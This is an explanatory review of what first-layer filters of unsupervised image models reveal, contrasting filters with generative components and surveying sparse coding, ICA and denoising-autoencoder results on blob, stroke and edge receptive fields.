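# What the first-layer filters of unsupervised image models show: blob, stroke and edge detectors

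## What a filter is, and what counts as a blob, a stroke or an edge

An unsupervised image model is a neural network, or a related statistical model, that learns from pictures without labels for what they show. Each unit in its first layer connects directly to the pixels, with one weight per pixel, so its weights can be arranged in the shape of the image and viewed as a picture. These pictures often resemble spots, pieces of pen line or edges, and since the 1990s researchers have treated the resemblance as evidence of what a model has learned. Filter inspection means drawing such conclusions from how the weights look. How much it can support depends on a few definitions that the literature mostly leaves to visual judgment.

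A first-layer unit multiplies each pixel by a matching weight and adds up the products (the dot product). It then adds a constant, the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinearity, often the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, y = s(w·x + b), where x is the image and w is the vector of weights, called the filter. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) uses the word in this sense and displays each filter as a small picture. In a common display convention, used in the undated University of Toronto lecture slide *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, white marks a positive weight and black a negative one. Mid-grey marks a weight near zero, which means that the pixel has little effect on the unit's output.

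### How the models learn, and from what

An autoencoder trains without labels by using the image itself as the target. An encoder computes the unit values y from the image x, a decoder turns them back into an image, z = W′y + b′, and training reduces the difference between z and x. Some decoders also apply a sigmoid to the result. Other unsupervised models learn to assign high probability to images like those in the training set.

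A model is under-complete if it has fewer hidden units than input dimensions and over-complete if it has more. For patches of 12 × 12 pixels, which have 144 dimensions, Vincent and colleagues trained an under-complete autoencoder with 50 hidden units and over-complete ones with 200. An over-complete autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly by copying it, without learning anything about images. To prevent this, researchers change the training, for instance by adding a penalty that keeps most units inactive, or by corrupting the input and training the network to recover the original.

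An under-complete autoencoder cannot copy everything in its input. In the simplest case, a purely linear autoencoder trained with squared error, it keeps the same subspace as the leading principal components. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of images varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. On patches from photographs, the leading components are smooth and spread over the whole patch (overall brightness, then slow gradients), and the fine detail comes last. Vincent and colleagues point out that the autoencoder's individual filters need not match the principal components or even be perpendicular to each other. The filters can be remixed in any invertible way, provided the decoder undoes it. Two such networks can therefore reconstruct equally well while their filter pictures look nothing alike, so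 the pictures should be interpreted with caution.

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of image. One is natural photographs, from which researchers usually cut small squares called patches. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) used patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 1,000 images in the van Hateren collection, which holds more than 4,000 black-and-white nature scenes. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) used 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from a collection prepared by the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field.

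The standard handwriting dataset is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of the digits 0 to 9, each 28 × 28 pixels in greyscale. The model takes the whole digit as input, so a filter can cover a loop or an entire numeral. The remaining datasets are artificial images. Vincent and colleagues used a benchmark that includes white rectangles on black, to be classified as tall or wide, and shapes to be classified as convex or concave. Other researchers generate images whose statistics they choose, so they know in advance what there is to find.

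Researchers usually whiten photographs before training. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so a few smooth directions account for most of the variance. Whitening rescales the data until the pixels are uncorrelated and every direction has equal variance, which damps smooth variation and boosts fine detail. Ruslim and colleagues get a similar effect by imitating the early visual system. At each point, they subtract a slightly wider local average from a narrower one (Gaussian windows with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1 pixels), then adjust for local contrast. Olshausen and Field's patches come already whitened. For MNIST, Vincent and colleagues only scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1. Differences between filters learned from photographs and from digits may therefore be partly due to whitening.

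### Names for shapes

Three properties are enough to distinguish the usual types of filter, such as blobs, strokes and edges: how much of the image the weights cover, how elongated the covered region is, and how often the weights change sign across it.

| Name | Extent | Elongation | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local blob detector | A few pixels across | About as long as wide | None, or one surrounding ring of opposite sign |
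| Global blob detector | Much of the image | Slight | Few; mostly one sign |
| Stroke detector | Part of the image | Clearly longer than wide | None along its length; often a band of opposite sign at each side |
| Gabor filter | Part of the image | Varies, but with a definite orientation | One or more, in parallel stripes |

Vincent and colleagues use the term "local blob detector". They also write of "ink blob" detectors on digits and use "stroke detector" for filters of the denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted images. *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* (2012) sorts filters into those like Gabor functions, those like dots, and those that look noisy. In the neuroscience literature, Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, use "globular" for fields with a centre and an opposing surround,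 which they describe as the difference between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) spots. "Global blob detector" is a plain description, not an established term. Anatomists also use "blob" for certain regions of the primate visual cortex, a meaning unrelated to filter shape.

Only the Gabor filter has a formula. It is a wave seen through a bell-shaped window:

G(x, y) = A · cos(2πf x′ + φ) · exp(−x′²/(2σ_x²) − y′²/(2σ_y²))

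with x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ and y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ.

The filter is centred at (x₀, y₀), and θ sets its orientation. The coordinate x′ runs across the stripes and y′ along them. A is the strength of the wave, f its frequency in cycles per pixel, and φ its phase. The window's widths along x′ and y′ are σ_x and σ_y. When φ is zero, the filter has a light bar in the middle and dark flanks. Setting φ to a quarter-cycle gives the classic edge detector, which is light on one side and dark on the other. Gabor functions became the standard description partly because they also fit many cells in the visual cortex, the usual biological comparison for these filters.

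To compare filters of different sizes, *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* measures the window in wavelengths, as n_x = σ_x f across the stripes and n_y = σ_y f along them. Changing just these two numbers can turn one named shape into another. With φ at zero and n_x at 0.1, the first sign change falls 2.5 standard deviations from the centre, where the window has dropped to about 4% of its peak, so the wave is not visible. If n_y is also 0.1, the picture is a round spot. If n_y is 0.5, it is a bar five times as long as it is wide, which would pass for a stroke on digits. When n_x is raised to 0.5, the weight half a wavelength from the centre is about −0.61 times the central value, and the stripes are clearly visible.

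Blobs, strokes and edges shade into each other, so researchers have to choose where to divide them. A Gabor function cannot describe a centre with a full ring around it, because the function has stripes rather than rings. Bornschein and colleagues separated out the globular fields before fitting Gabor functions to the rest, which avoided fitting the formula to shapes it does not describe. The fit can fail even for suitable shapes. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* describes its fitting procedure as "not very reliable" and discards the poor fits.

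The choice of name also depends on the training data. Erhan and colleagues remark that filters often look like stroke detectors after training on digits and like edge detectors after training on photographs. The shapes do differ, but a narrow light bar with faint dark flanks fits both descriptions, and an observer who knows that the network was trained on handwriting will be inclined to call it a stroke. Stroke-like features also don't always come from the first layer. In *Switched linear encoding with rectified linear autoencoders* (2013), a two-layer autoencoder trained on MNIST had 64 first-layer features that seemed to follow the principal axes of the data, and the small segments of pen stroke appeared among its 1,024 second-layer features.

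### Filters are not components

A model uses a filter to calculate a unit's value from an image. When the model generates or reconstructs an image, the calculation runs the other way, and each unit adds its own pattern to the result. That pattern is the unit's component, also called a basis function or an atom. Filters and components are easy to mix up because they have the same number of entries and make the same sort of picture.

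An image of two pixels is enough to show the difference. Suppose every image is a sum of two overlapping spots. One spot is centred on the left pixel and spills half its brightness onto the right, so its component is (1, 0.5). The other is its mirror image, (0.5, 1). If the left spot has strength 3 and the right spot strength 1, the image is

3 × (1, 0.5) + 1 × (0.5, 1) = (3.5, 2.5).

If a unit is to measure the strength of the left spot, its output must not depend on the right one. Its filter must give 1 on (1, 0.5) and 0 on (0.5, 1). Only the filter (1.33, −0.67) does this, and the filter for the right spot is (−0.67, 1.33). On the image above, the left filter gives 1.33 × 3.5 − 0.67 × 2.5, which is 3 with unrounded weights, and the right filter gives 1.

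The component itself would not work as a filter. On an image that holds only the right spot, (0.5, 1), the weights (1, 0.5) give a response of 1, although the left spot is absent. The filter's negative weight subtracts what spills over from the neighbouring spot.

The effect carries over to longer rows of pixels. If every pixel in a long row is the centre of a spot that spills 0.4 of its brightness onto each neighbour, the filter that recovers the strength of one spot has weight 1.67 at the centre, −0.83 on either side and 0.42 one step further out. The sign keeps flipping and the size keeps halving at each step. Although all the components are smooth and positive, the filter for a wide spot is a narrow spot with an opposing surround.

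Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, worked out the general rule for brain recordings, where the same confusion could lead a surgeon to the wrong tissue. If a linear model has as many units as inputs, and the units are linearly independent, the matrix of components is the transposed inverse of the matrix of filters, as in the two-pixel calculation. If the model has fewer units than inputs, and their outputs are uncorrelated, each component is proportional to Σw, where w is the unit's filter and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data (the table of how every pixel varies with every other). Recovering the component in this case therefore requires Σ as well as w.

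A picture of a filter partly shows what the unit has to cancel, as well as the signal it detects. In one of their examples, two classes of data differ only in the first of two measurement channels, and the second channel has a correlation of just 0.04 with the class. The best linear classifier still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second helps to cancel it. This raises the correlation with the class from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses a signal along (1, 0) and an unrelated disturbance, called a distractor, along (1, 1). The filter that extracts the signal is (1, −1). If the distractor changes direction, the filter has to change too, even though the signal's direction has not changed.

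Whitening removes most of this problem. Suppose the strengths of the two spots vary independently, each with variance 1. The two pixels then have a correlation of 0.8, and the direction (1, 1), where both brighten together, has nine times the variance of (1, −1). Whitening rescales these two directions to equal variance. If it also keeps the original pixel axes, the whitened pixels are the two strengths themselves, and both the filter and the component for the left spot are (1, 0).

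Whitening generally makes such components perpendicular but does not place each on its own pixel, as it does in this example. The agreement between filter and component does generalise, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the exact condition: the two directions coincide only when the covariance is isotropic, that is, equal in all directions.

The filter (1, 0), however, applies to the whitened image. To respond in the same way to the original photograph, a unit would need the weights (1.33, −0.67). The same unit can therefore be drawn correctly in two ways, as a bare spot for the whitened image or as a spot with a surround for the original.

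In some autoencoders, the filter and the component are identical by design because the decoder reuses the encoder's weights, which are then called "tied". Vincent and colleagues showed filters from tied networks trained on photographs and reported similar filters without tying. The denoising network in *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* had no such constraint, yet its input and output weights came out the same up to a scaling factor. A picture of a filter can therefore also show the component, but this has to be checked case by case.

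### Three claims that people make from one picture

Someone who points at a filter and says "stroke detector" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that a unit responds to the pattern its filter shows. For a first-layer unit, this is exactly true in one sense. Among all inputs of a given length (the square root of the summed squares of the pixels), the one that points in the same direction as the weights gives the largest dot product. Erhan and colleagues start from this fact when they search for the inputs that most activate units deeper in a network. *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* (Grinberg, Hopfield and Krotov, 2019) normalises every patch to a fixed length, which makes the filter a fair picture of what activates a unit most.

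Real images do not cover every direction in pixel space, though, so a unit may never receive its preferred input. In the two-pixel world, the left unit's preferred input of length 1 is (0.89, −0.45), which gives a response of 1.49. The left spot scaled to the same length gives only 0.89. But if spot strengths are never negative, no image in that world has a negative pixel, so the preferred input never occurs. MNIST pixels are never negative either, since they run from 0 to 1. Within that range, the input with the largest response is white wherever the weight is positive and black everywhere else, regardless of the size of the weights. If a filter has faint, scattered positive weights, this image may look nothing like the stroke visible in the filter.

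A stronger claim is that the data are built from such patterns. A picture of filters supports this only where the filters match the components of the data. In the two-pixel example, reading the filters as building blocks would suggest that the data contain light pixels beside dark ones, when they contain only overlapping bright spots. Reconstruction is better evidence. According to the Toronto slide, adding together a subset of its 100 units' features can reconstruct any handwritten 2 very accurately. This shows that the features are sufficient for reconstruction, but not that they are the parts from which people make digits, because many different sets of patterns can add up to the same images. Haufe and colleagues similarly warn that the components their formula returns are only as good as the assumptions that produced the filters.

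The strongest claim is that the network relies on these patterns to do its work. A picture of the weights can't establish this, because later layers may ignore a unit whose filter shows a clear pattern and use information from one whose filter looks like noise. Testing the claim requires measuring performance, ideally with the filters in question altered or removed. Vincent and colleagues inspect filters to see what kind of detector has formed, but they judge how useful a representation is by the accuracy of a classifier that takes it as input.

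*LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) cites work by Bau and colleagues on networks trained with labels. In that work, only 71% of the filters in AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, counted as interpretable, and a network's performance seemed not to depend on how interpretable its filters were. The count covers more than the first layer, and the work does not directly test unsupervised models, but it is a reason not to assume that a network relies on its first-layer filters just because they look good.

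## Sparse coding on photographs: edges, and a disputed share of blobs

The most influential filter pictures come from models trained on photographs, and researchers have used them to make a claim about the brain as well. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a model on patches of nature scenes and obtained small, oriented edge patterns. These looked like the receptive fields of simple cells, a class of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1). A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark that drives it. Like a first-layer unit, a simple cell sums the light across its field roughly linearly. The resemblance suggested that the cortex, like the model, might describe each image with few active units. But later recordings showed that some simple cells have round, unoriented fields, which the model had not produced.

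### The sparse coding objective

Sparse coding treats an image patch x as a sum of components, each multiplied by a coefficient. If the components are the columns of a matrix A and the coefficients are the entries of a vector s, the reconstruction is As. Lian, Grayden and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding*, give the cost that Olshausen and Field minimised as

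E(A, s) = ½‖x − As‖² + λ Σᵢ Q(sᵢ).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. Q is a penalty on a unit's activity, and λ sets how much extra error to accept in exchange for less activity. A common choice is Q(s) = |s|, which makes the penalty the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, known as the ℓ1 norm.

To see the effect of the ℓ1 penalty, suppose there are two units whose components have length 1 and are at right angles, and a patch that also has length 1. If the patch lies along one component, the coefficients are 1 and 0, and the penalty is 1. If it lies halfway between them, both coefficients are 0.71 and the penalty is 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the training objective differs only in the penalty. Over many patches, the penalty turns the components towards patterns that tend to occur one at a time.

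Training alternates between s and A. With the components fixed, the coefficients for each patch settle according to

ds/dt = Aᵀr − λQ′(s), where r = x − As.

Here r is the residual, the part of the patch that the active units have not yet accounted for. Each unit's drive is the dot product of its component with this residual. When a unit becomes active, it removes its component from the residual, which weakens the drive to every unit with a similar component.

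With the coefficients fixed, the components then change in proportion to ⟨r sᵀ⟩, the average over patches of residual times coefficient. Each component absorbs a little of the error that remained while its unit was active. Training must also limit the length of the components, because doubling every component and halving every coefficient would otherwise halve the ℓ1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

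Because sparse coding units compete, a unit does not compute a fixed dot product with the image. Strictly speaking, it has no filter, and the published pictures show components. Comparing these with cells requires first working out what each unit would respond to.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 components on 16 × 16-pixel patches of images they had first whitened with a filter. Lian and colleagues note that this filter resembles the centre-surround fields of retinal cells. The trained components were local, oriented and tuned to a limited range of stripe widths.

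Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, ran a version of the experiment on 137 whitened photographs from the van Hateren collection. They trained 500 components on 16 × 16 patches, in 4,000 batches of 250. With the ℓ1 penalty, the reconstructions left about 21% of the variance unexplained, and the components were again oriented edges.

### Independent component analysis

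In 1997 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reached much the same pictures from a different starting point. They were looking for outputs that are statistically independent of one another, and their method, independent component analysis (ICA), has no error term. It assumes that each patch is exactly As, with as many components as pixels. The coefficients are then s = Wx, where W is the inverse of A, and each row wᵢ of W is a filter in the full sense. Training looks for the W that maximises the average over patches of

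log |det W| + Σᵢ log p(wᵢ·x),

where p is a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The sum is high when most outputs are close to zero and a few are large. Shrinking every filter to nothing would also make it high, but the determinant term rules this out. That term falls without limit as filters shrink or become copies of one another, so the units have to differ.

Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on whitened patches of 12 × 12 pixels. The filters were local and oriented, and some were Gabor-like. The paper's title, *The "independent components" of natural scenes are edge filters*, gives the result.

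On whitened data, sparse coding and ICA are closely related. If the filters are perpendicular and have length 1, ICA's determinant term is zero, and maximising the rest of its objective means minimising −Σ log p(wᵢ·x). This is a sparse coding penalty with Q = −log p. If p is proportional to e^(−|s|), the penalty is the ℓ1 norm plus a constant. Because the two methods optimise nearly the same objective, their agreement on edges is weaker confirmation than it first appears.

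### Why principal components look so different

Principal component analysis of the same photographs gives no local edges. It uses only the covariance between pixels, which in photographs depends mainly on how far apart two pixels are and hardly at all on where they sit in the patch. The principal components are therefore close to plain waves that span the whole patch, without the window that makes a Gabor function local.

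Whitening gives every direction in the data equal variance. Principal component analysis then cannot distinguish between waves, edges and single pixels, because any full set of perpendicular patterns does equally well. Sparse coding and ICA still can, because they also use non-Gaussian statistics.

Changing the objective can make even principal components local. *Efficient Visual Coding* (2013) applies a sparse variant of principal component analysis to natural images and gets centre-surround spots. Sparse coding trained on that layer's output then gives the usual oriented edges. This order matches the anatomy, since cells in the retina respond to spots and cells in the cortex respond to edges. But some cells in the cortex also respond to spots, which is harder to explain.

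### The cells that early models missed

Experimenters used to search for simple cells with bars and gratings at various angles, which made it easy to miss a cell with no preferred angle. Reverse correlation avoids this problem. The experimenter shows a long series of varied patterns, then averages the ones that came just before the cell fired. The average estimates the receptive field and can have any shape.

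In 2002 Dario Ringach published receptive fields he had measured in macaque monkeys by reverse correlation. He fitted Gabor functions to them. For some cells, n_x and n_y were both close to zero, as they are for a round spot.

*The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (2013) compares these cells with the predictions of its own sparse model, which produced oriented fields with several stripes and no round spots. Ringach had already pointed out the same failing in many other sparse coding models.

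Lian and colleagues note that an earlier study of cats also found round fields, and that other experimenters had recorded unoriented cells in every layer of V1. Round fields are still a minority. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) reports that most macaque cells have between two and five subfields (separate light or dark regions), but adds that such measurements are still somewhat controversial.

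### Adding components or letting the strongest win

Bornschein and colleagues proposed that the blobs are missing because sparse coding and ICA wrongly model an image as a sum of components. When one branch passes in front of another, the nearer branch hides the farther one, so their brightnesses do not add. To test whether this matters, they built two models that differ only in how they combine components.

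Both models have units that are either on or off, each with the same small probability of being on, and both add Gaussian noise to the finished patch. In the additive model, a pixel's value is the sum of the active components there. In the other model, the active component with the largest absolute value alone sets the pixel. This only approximates occlusion, because it ignores depth. It is accurate when all components are equally bright, but when a dark twig crosses a bright one, the pixel can take the value of the twig behind.

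The two models also learn the sparsity and noise level from the data, two settings that researchers usually choose by hand. Bornschein and colleagues first tested the learning procedures on artificial patches made from ten horizontal and vertical bars, and both models recovered the bars in most runs. The maximum model got stuck in poor solutions more often, but this made no visible difference to the share of blobs it learned from photographs.

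For the main experiments, they cut patches from the van Hateren photographs and passed them through a centre-surround filter to imitate the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. They varied the number of units, repeating each run five times, and also trained standard sparse coding with continuous coefficients on the same patches.

All three models learned many Gabor-like fields, but they differed widely in how many globular ones they learned:

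- Standard sparse coding gave the fewest. Its share rose with the number of units but stayed low.
- The additive on/off model gave consistently more, though still far fewer than the animal recordings.
- The maximum model gave by far the most, with little dependence on the number of units.

The recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice fell between the predictions of the two on/off models. The maximum model came closest, though its predictions tended to be too high.

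The animal figures are not fully comparable with each other. Bornschein and colleagues obtained the macaque figure by applying their own classification to Ringach's recordings. The ferret and mouse figures come from other laboratories' reports, and the mouse figure covers cells with a single subfield. A single subfield can be elongated, so the mouse figure may include some fields closer to strokes than to blobs.

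Their explanation for the blobs is easy to check on a 3 × 3 pixel patch. An upright Gabor pattern could have weight 1 at the centre, 0.6 above and below, −0.5 on the left and right, and −0.3 in the corners. Rotating it by 90 degrees gives a horizontal one. Adding the two at half strength gives 1 at the centre, 0.05 at the four nearest neighbours and −0.3 in the corners, which is a small bright spot with darker surroundings. A model with adjustable coefficients can therefore make a spot out of two edges and does not need a separate component for it.

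If units can only be on or off, the same sum is twice as strong, with 2 at the centre. Spots in the filtered photographs are about as intense as edges, so this one is too bright to match. Under the maximum rule, the centre is 1, all four neighbours are 0.6 and the corners are −0.3, which makes a plus sign. No on or off setting of these two edges gives a spot of the right strength, so the model does better with a separate component for it.

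The role of the blobs in the model fits this account. In the example reconstructions from the maximum model, blobs represented corners and the ends of branches, while Gabor components followed edges. The maximum model also used fewer components per patch, four or five on average, compared with seven or eight for the additive on/off model at the same size.

The model that looks most like the cortex reconstructed images less accurately than the other two. On four example patches, its normalised error ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for the additive on/off model and 0.08 to 0.12 for standard sparse coding.

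### How much depends on preprocessing

Bornschein and colleagues repeated the comparison with zero-phase whitening instead, which changes the image as little as possible. This lowered the maximum model's share of blobs and made the Gabor-like fields of both on/off models longer. In another control, they split the filtered image into separate channels for positive and negative values, like the LGN's ON and OFF cells, which respond to light and dark spots. They also fixed both models at the same sparsity. The maximum model gave a much higher share of blobs than the additive one every time.

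The ranking is therefore solid, but the percentages, which one would need to match a model to a species, are not. To estimate a receptive field, Bornschein and colleagues also convolved each learned component with the same centre-surround filter they had used on the images. This step gives a compact spot a surround even if the component has none. It is the same for both models, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it helps make the spots look like the cells.

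### Blobs without occlusion

Additive models can also produce many blobs. In 2007 Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer kept the additive model but penalized the number of active units instead of their total activity, and the model learned a wide variety of shapes, including unoriented ones. Olshausen later got unoriented components by training many more units than input dimensions, with new shapes appearing as the ratio approached ten to one.

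Bornschein and colleagues reply that both results depend on a sparsity level that the researchers set by hand. In one study, the researchers picked the level that best matched the recordings. It remains open how many blobs those models would produce at the sparsity that best suits the images. This is a fair objection to treating the match with the recordings as a prediction, but it does not show that blobs require occlusion.

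The 3 × 3 patterns from before suggest why a stricter penalty has this effect. If every component is rescaled to length 1, making the spot from two edges takes two coefficients of 0.80, for an ℓ1 penalty of 1.61. Making it from a dedicated spot component takes one coefficient of 1.17. The dedicated component therefore lowers the penalty by 27% if the penalty is the ℓ1 norm, but by 50% if it counts active units. In a small model, a spot component takes the place of an edge component that might reduce the penalty more elsewhere. A model with many more units can include both.

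Rentzeperis and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty directly by comparing the ℓ1 penalty with three others that come closer to counting active units. Using the exact count as the penalty is computationally intractable. The ℓ1 penalty shrinks every coefficient, and other units make up for what the shrinking removed, which makes the code denser. With a threshold of 1, for example, the ℓ1 penalty reduces a coefficient of 3 to 2, whereas a hard threshold leaves it at 3.

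Rentzeperis and colleagues adjusted all four methods to the same reconstruction error, with 500 units each. CEL0, the method that most closely approximates a count of active units, gave the sparsest code and learned round fields as well as oriented ones. The other methods generally did not learn round fields. When the researchers raised the ℓ1 penalty until its code was about as sparse as CEL0's, the ℓ1 model learned round fields too, but its reconstruction error roughly tripled. At CEL0's level of sparsity, the ℓ1 model needed about 5,000 units to reconstruct as well as CEL0 did with 500.

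Blobs do not require on/off units either. *Nonlinear Spike-And-Slab Sparse Coding for Interpretable Image Encoding* (Shelton, Sheikh and colleagues, 2015) combined the maximum rule with coefficients that can be exactly zero or take a continuous range of values. The model had 500 components and was trained on 50,000 photograph patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It used about six components per patch, and the share of components that were blobs was within the range of the animal recordings.

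| Study | Rule for combining | Coefficients or penalty | Blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bornschein and colleagues | Sum | Continuous, standard penalty | Few |
| Bornschein and colleagues | Sum | On or off | More, but well below the animals |
| Bornschein and colleagues | Largest magnitude wins | On or off | Most, generally above the animals |
| Shelton and colleagues | Largest value wins | Zero or continuous | In the animals' range |
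| Rentzeperis and colleagues | Sum | Continuous, ℓ1 at the usual strength | Generally none |
| Rentzeperis and colleagues | Sum | Continuous, stronger ℓ1 | Present, at about triple the error |
| Rentzeperis and colleagues | Sum | Continuous, CEL0 | Present |

The maximum rule prevents a model from building a spot cleanly out of edges, and a penalty on the number of active units discourages it from doing so. Blobs are thus a sign that a model has some pressure against building spots from edges, and occlusion is one possible source of that pressure.

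The maximum rule has better support as a way of finding the parts of an image. Shelton and colleagues drew hundreds of overlapping strokes in a large artificial image and cut it into patches of 9 × 9 pixels with up to five strokes each, so they knew the true components. The maximum model learned single strokes and used about as many of them as each patch contained.

An additive model with an ℓ1 penalty learned no components that looked like strokes at any of three penalty strengths. With the weakest penalty, it combined nearly 80 of its 100 components for every patch and reconstructed the patches almost perfectly, even though the components were not the parts of the image.

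### From matching pictures to a claim about the cortex

Bell and Sejnowski suggested that simple cells form a natural information-theoretic coordinate system for images. Bornschein and colleagues conclude that V1 is optimised for occlusion, and Rentzeperis and colleagues conclude that it penalises something close to the number of active neurons. All three infer the cortex's objective from the appearance of a model's receptive fields. This inference works only to the extent that other objectives would have produced different fields.

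*Sparse models for Computer Vision* (2017) correctly describes sparseness as sufficient for receptive fields like those of simple cells to emerge, but this does not show that sparseness is necessary. Wiskott (2021), in *Visual Receptive Fields*, notes that models of how simple cells organise themselves start from various objectives. Training a network to remove noise from photographs also produces edge detectors.

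Training may not be needed to produce the shapes of simple-cell receptive fields. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* (2017) reproduces them with derivatives of Gaussian functions, which come from general assumptions about how a visual system should handle changes such as shifts and rescaling.

Finer details can fail to distinguish between penalties for the same reason. Rentzeperis and colleagues found that more of their components preferred vertical than any other orientation, and that these were also the most sharply tuned. Cells in V1 show a similar bias towards vertical and horizontal. But the components showed this pattern under all four penalties, so it reflects the photographs, or how they were prepared, more than any one penalty.

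The models differ in the share of blobs they learn. According to Bornschein and colleagues, earlier work with ICA, sparse autoencoders, restricted Boltzmann machines and the clustering method k-means had found no globular fields. But the share also depends on sparsity, over-completeness and preprocessing, and nobody knows which values of these are right for a living cortex.

V1 has roughly a hundred times as many neurons as there are LGN cells feeding it. The results of Rentzeperis and colleagues imply that an ℓ1 model with enough units could have both varied fields and good reconstruction. The researchers rule this out by arguing that V1 divides its neurons among many tasks, so that only a small multiple of the number of LGN cells is available for any one task. That is plausible, but their conclusion about the penalty then depends on a guess about how V1 divides its neurons.

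After training, they also had every method encode images with the components each method had learned. Sparsity and reconstruction error depended on the encoding method and hardly at all on which method had learned the components. A set with round fields did about as well as a set without them. If both sets score about equally well on the objective, then observing one of them in the cortex is weak evidence about that objective.

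It is also unclear whether neurons could carry out the calculation. Lian and colleagues list several ways the original sparse coding model conflicts with biology. Its units can have negative firing rates, its connections can change sign, and it does not separate ON and OFF inputs.

A sparse coding model that satisfies most of these constraints learned both oriented and unoriented fields. It also reproduced effects that the original model leaves out, such as the way a simple cell excited by a light spot is inhibited by a dark spot in the same place. These results make sparse coding a more credible account of V1, with evidence beyond the shape of the fields. They also show another way that blobs can arise without occlusion.

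A better test would change the stimulus and check whether cortical responses change as the model predicts. Bornschein and colleagues suggest recording from cells while an animal views two crossing lines. If the additive model is right, the response to the crossing should differ more from the responses to the separate lines than it would under the maximum model.

Development offers another test of sparse coding, but the results so far are ambiguous. Pietro Berkes and colleagues found that activity in ferret V1 becomes less sparse as the animal matures, while the sparse coding models they criticised become more sparse as they learn. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* notes that orientation tuning in ferrets sharpens over the same period, so the comparison is fair. It reports that sparse coding models can also become less sparse as they learn.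 This resolves the apparent contradiction, but if sparse coding is compatible with both rising and falling sparseness, the trend alone can't be evidence for or against it.

Changing what an animal sees is more informative. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* reports that sparse coding accounts for the altered receptive fields of animals raised under several kinds of abnormal visual input. It also proposes a new experiment to test the role of sparsity, in which animals would grow up viewing computer-generated noise whose pixels vary independently and occasionally take extreme values.

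A sparse coding model trained on images whose sparse components are single pixels should learn tiny spots instead of edges. If sparse coding of visual experience shapes the fields of simple cells, animals shown such images should also develop spot detectors, even if they get a little ordinary visual experience. If they developed normal edge detectors anyway, that would be strong evidence against the idea.

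## Denoising autoencoders: blobs that grow into strokes

A sparse coding model learns edges because its objective penalises activity. A denoising autoencoder learns similar edge detectors from photographs without such a penalty, by learning to repair damaged images. On handwritten digits, the size of its filters seems to depend on how badly researchers damage the training images. With no damage, most filters look like random grey patches; with more damage, blobs, pen strokes and parts of digits appear. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues introduced the method and published the first of these digit filters in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (2008). Two years later, Vincent and colleagues added photographs and a comparison with other ways of training.

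### Learning to repair images

Training repeats four steps for every image x:

1. Corrupt the image with random noise to get a damaged copy, x̃.
2. Encode the damaged copy: y = s(Wx̃ + b).
3. Decode the result into an image z, with a final sigmoid if the images are digits.
4. Compare z with the clean image x, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

An ordinary autoencoder follows the same procedure without noise. For photographs, the difference in step 4 is the squared error. For digits, it is the cross-entropy, −Σ[x log z + (1 − x) log(1 − z)], which suits pixel values between 0 and 1. With noise, copying the input doesn't work, even with more units than pixels, because a perfect copy of x̃ would include the damage. Each image also gets new damage each time it is used in training. After training, the encoder receives clean images.

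Vincent and colleagues tried three kinds of noise:

- Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel. Its standard deviation, σ, sets the strength.
- Masking noise sets a randomly chosen fraction of the pixels to zero.
- Salt-and-pepper noise sets a randomly chosen fraction to either the lowest or the highest possible value, with equal chance.

In MNIST images, zero is black, the background colour, so a masked pixel looks the same as the background. The network can distinguish a gap in a pen line from real background only by using the surrounding pixels. Most of a digit image is already black, so masking 25% of its 784 pixels changes far fewer than 196 of them.

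### Photographs: noise gives edges, weight decay does not

In the photograph experiments, Vincent and colleagues trained each network on whitened patches of 12 × 12 pixels for 500,000 weight updates. They varied the number of units and how they kept the network from copying its input.

| Hidden units | Training | Typical filters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No noise | Local blobs |
| 200 | No noise | No visible structure |
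| 200 | No noise, weight decay at ten strengths | Some local blobs, never edges |
| 200 | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Gabor-like edges |
| 100 | Salt-and-pepper noise, 10% | Gabor-like edges, slightly less local |
| 100 | Masking noise, 55% | Gratings (stripes across much of the patch) and edges |

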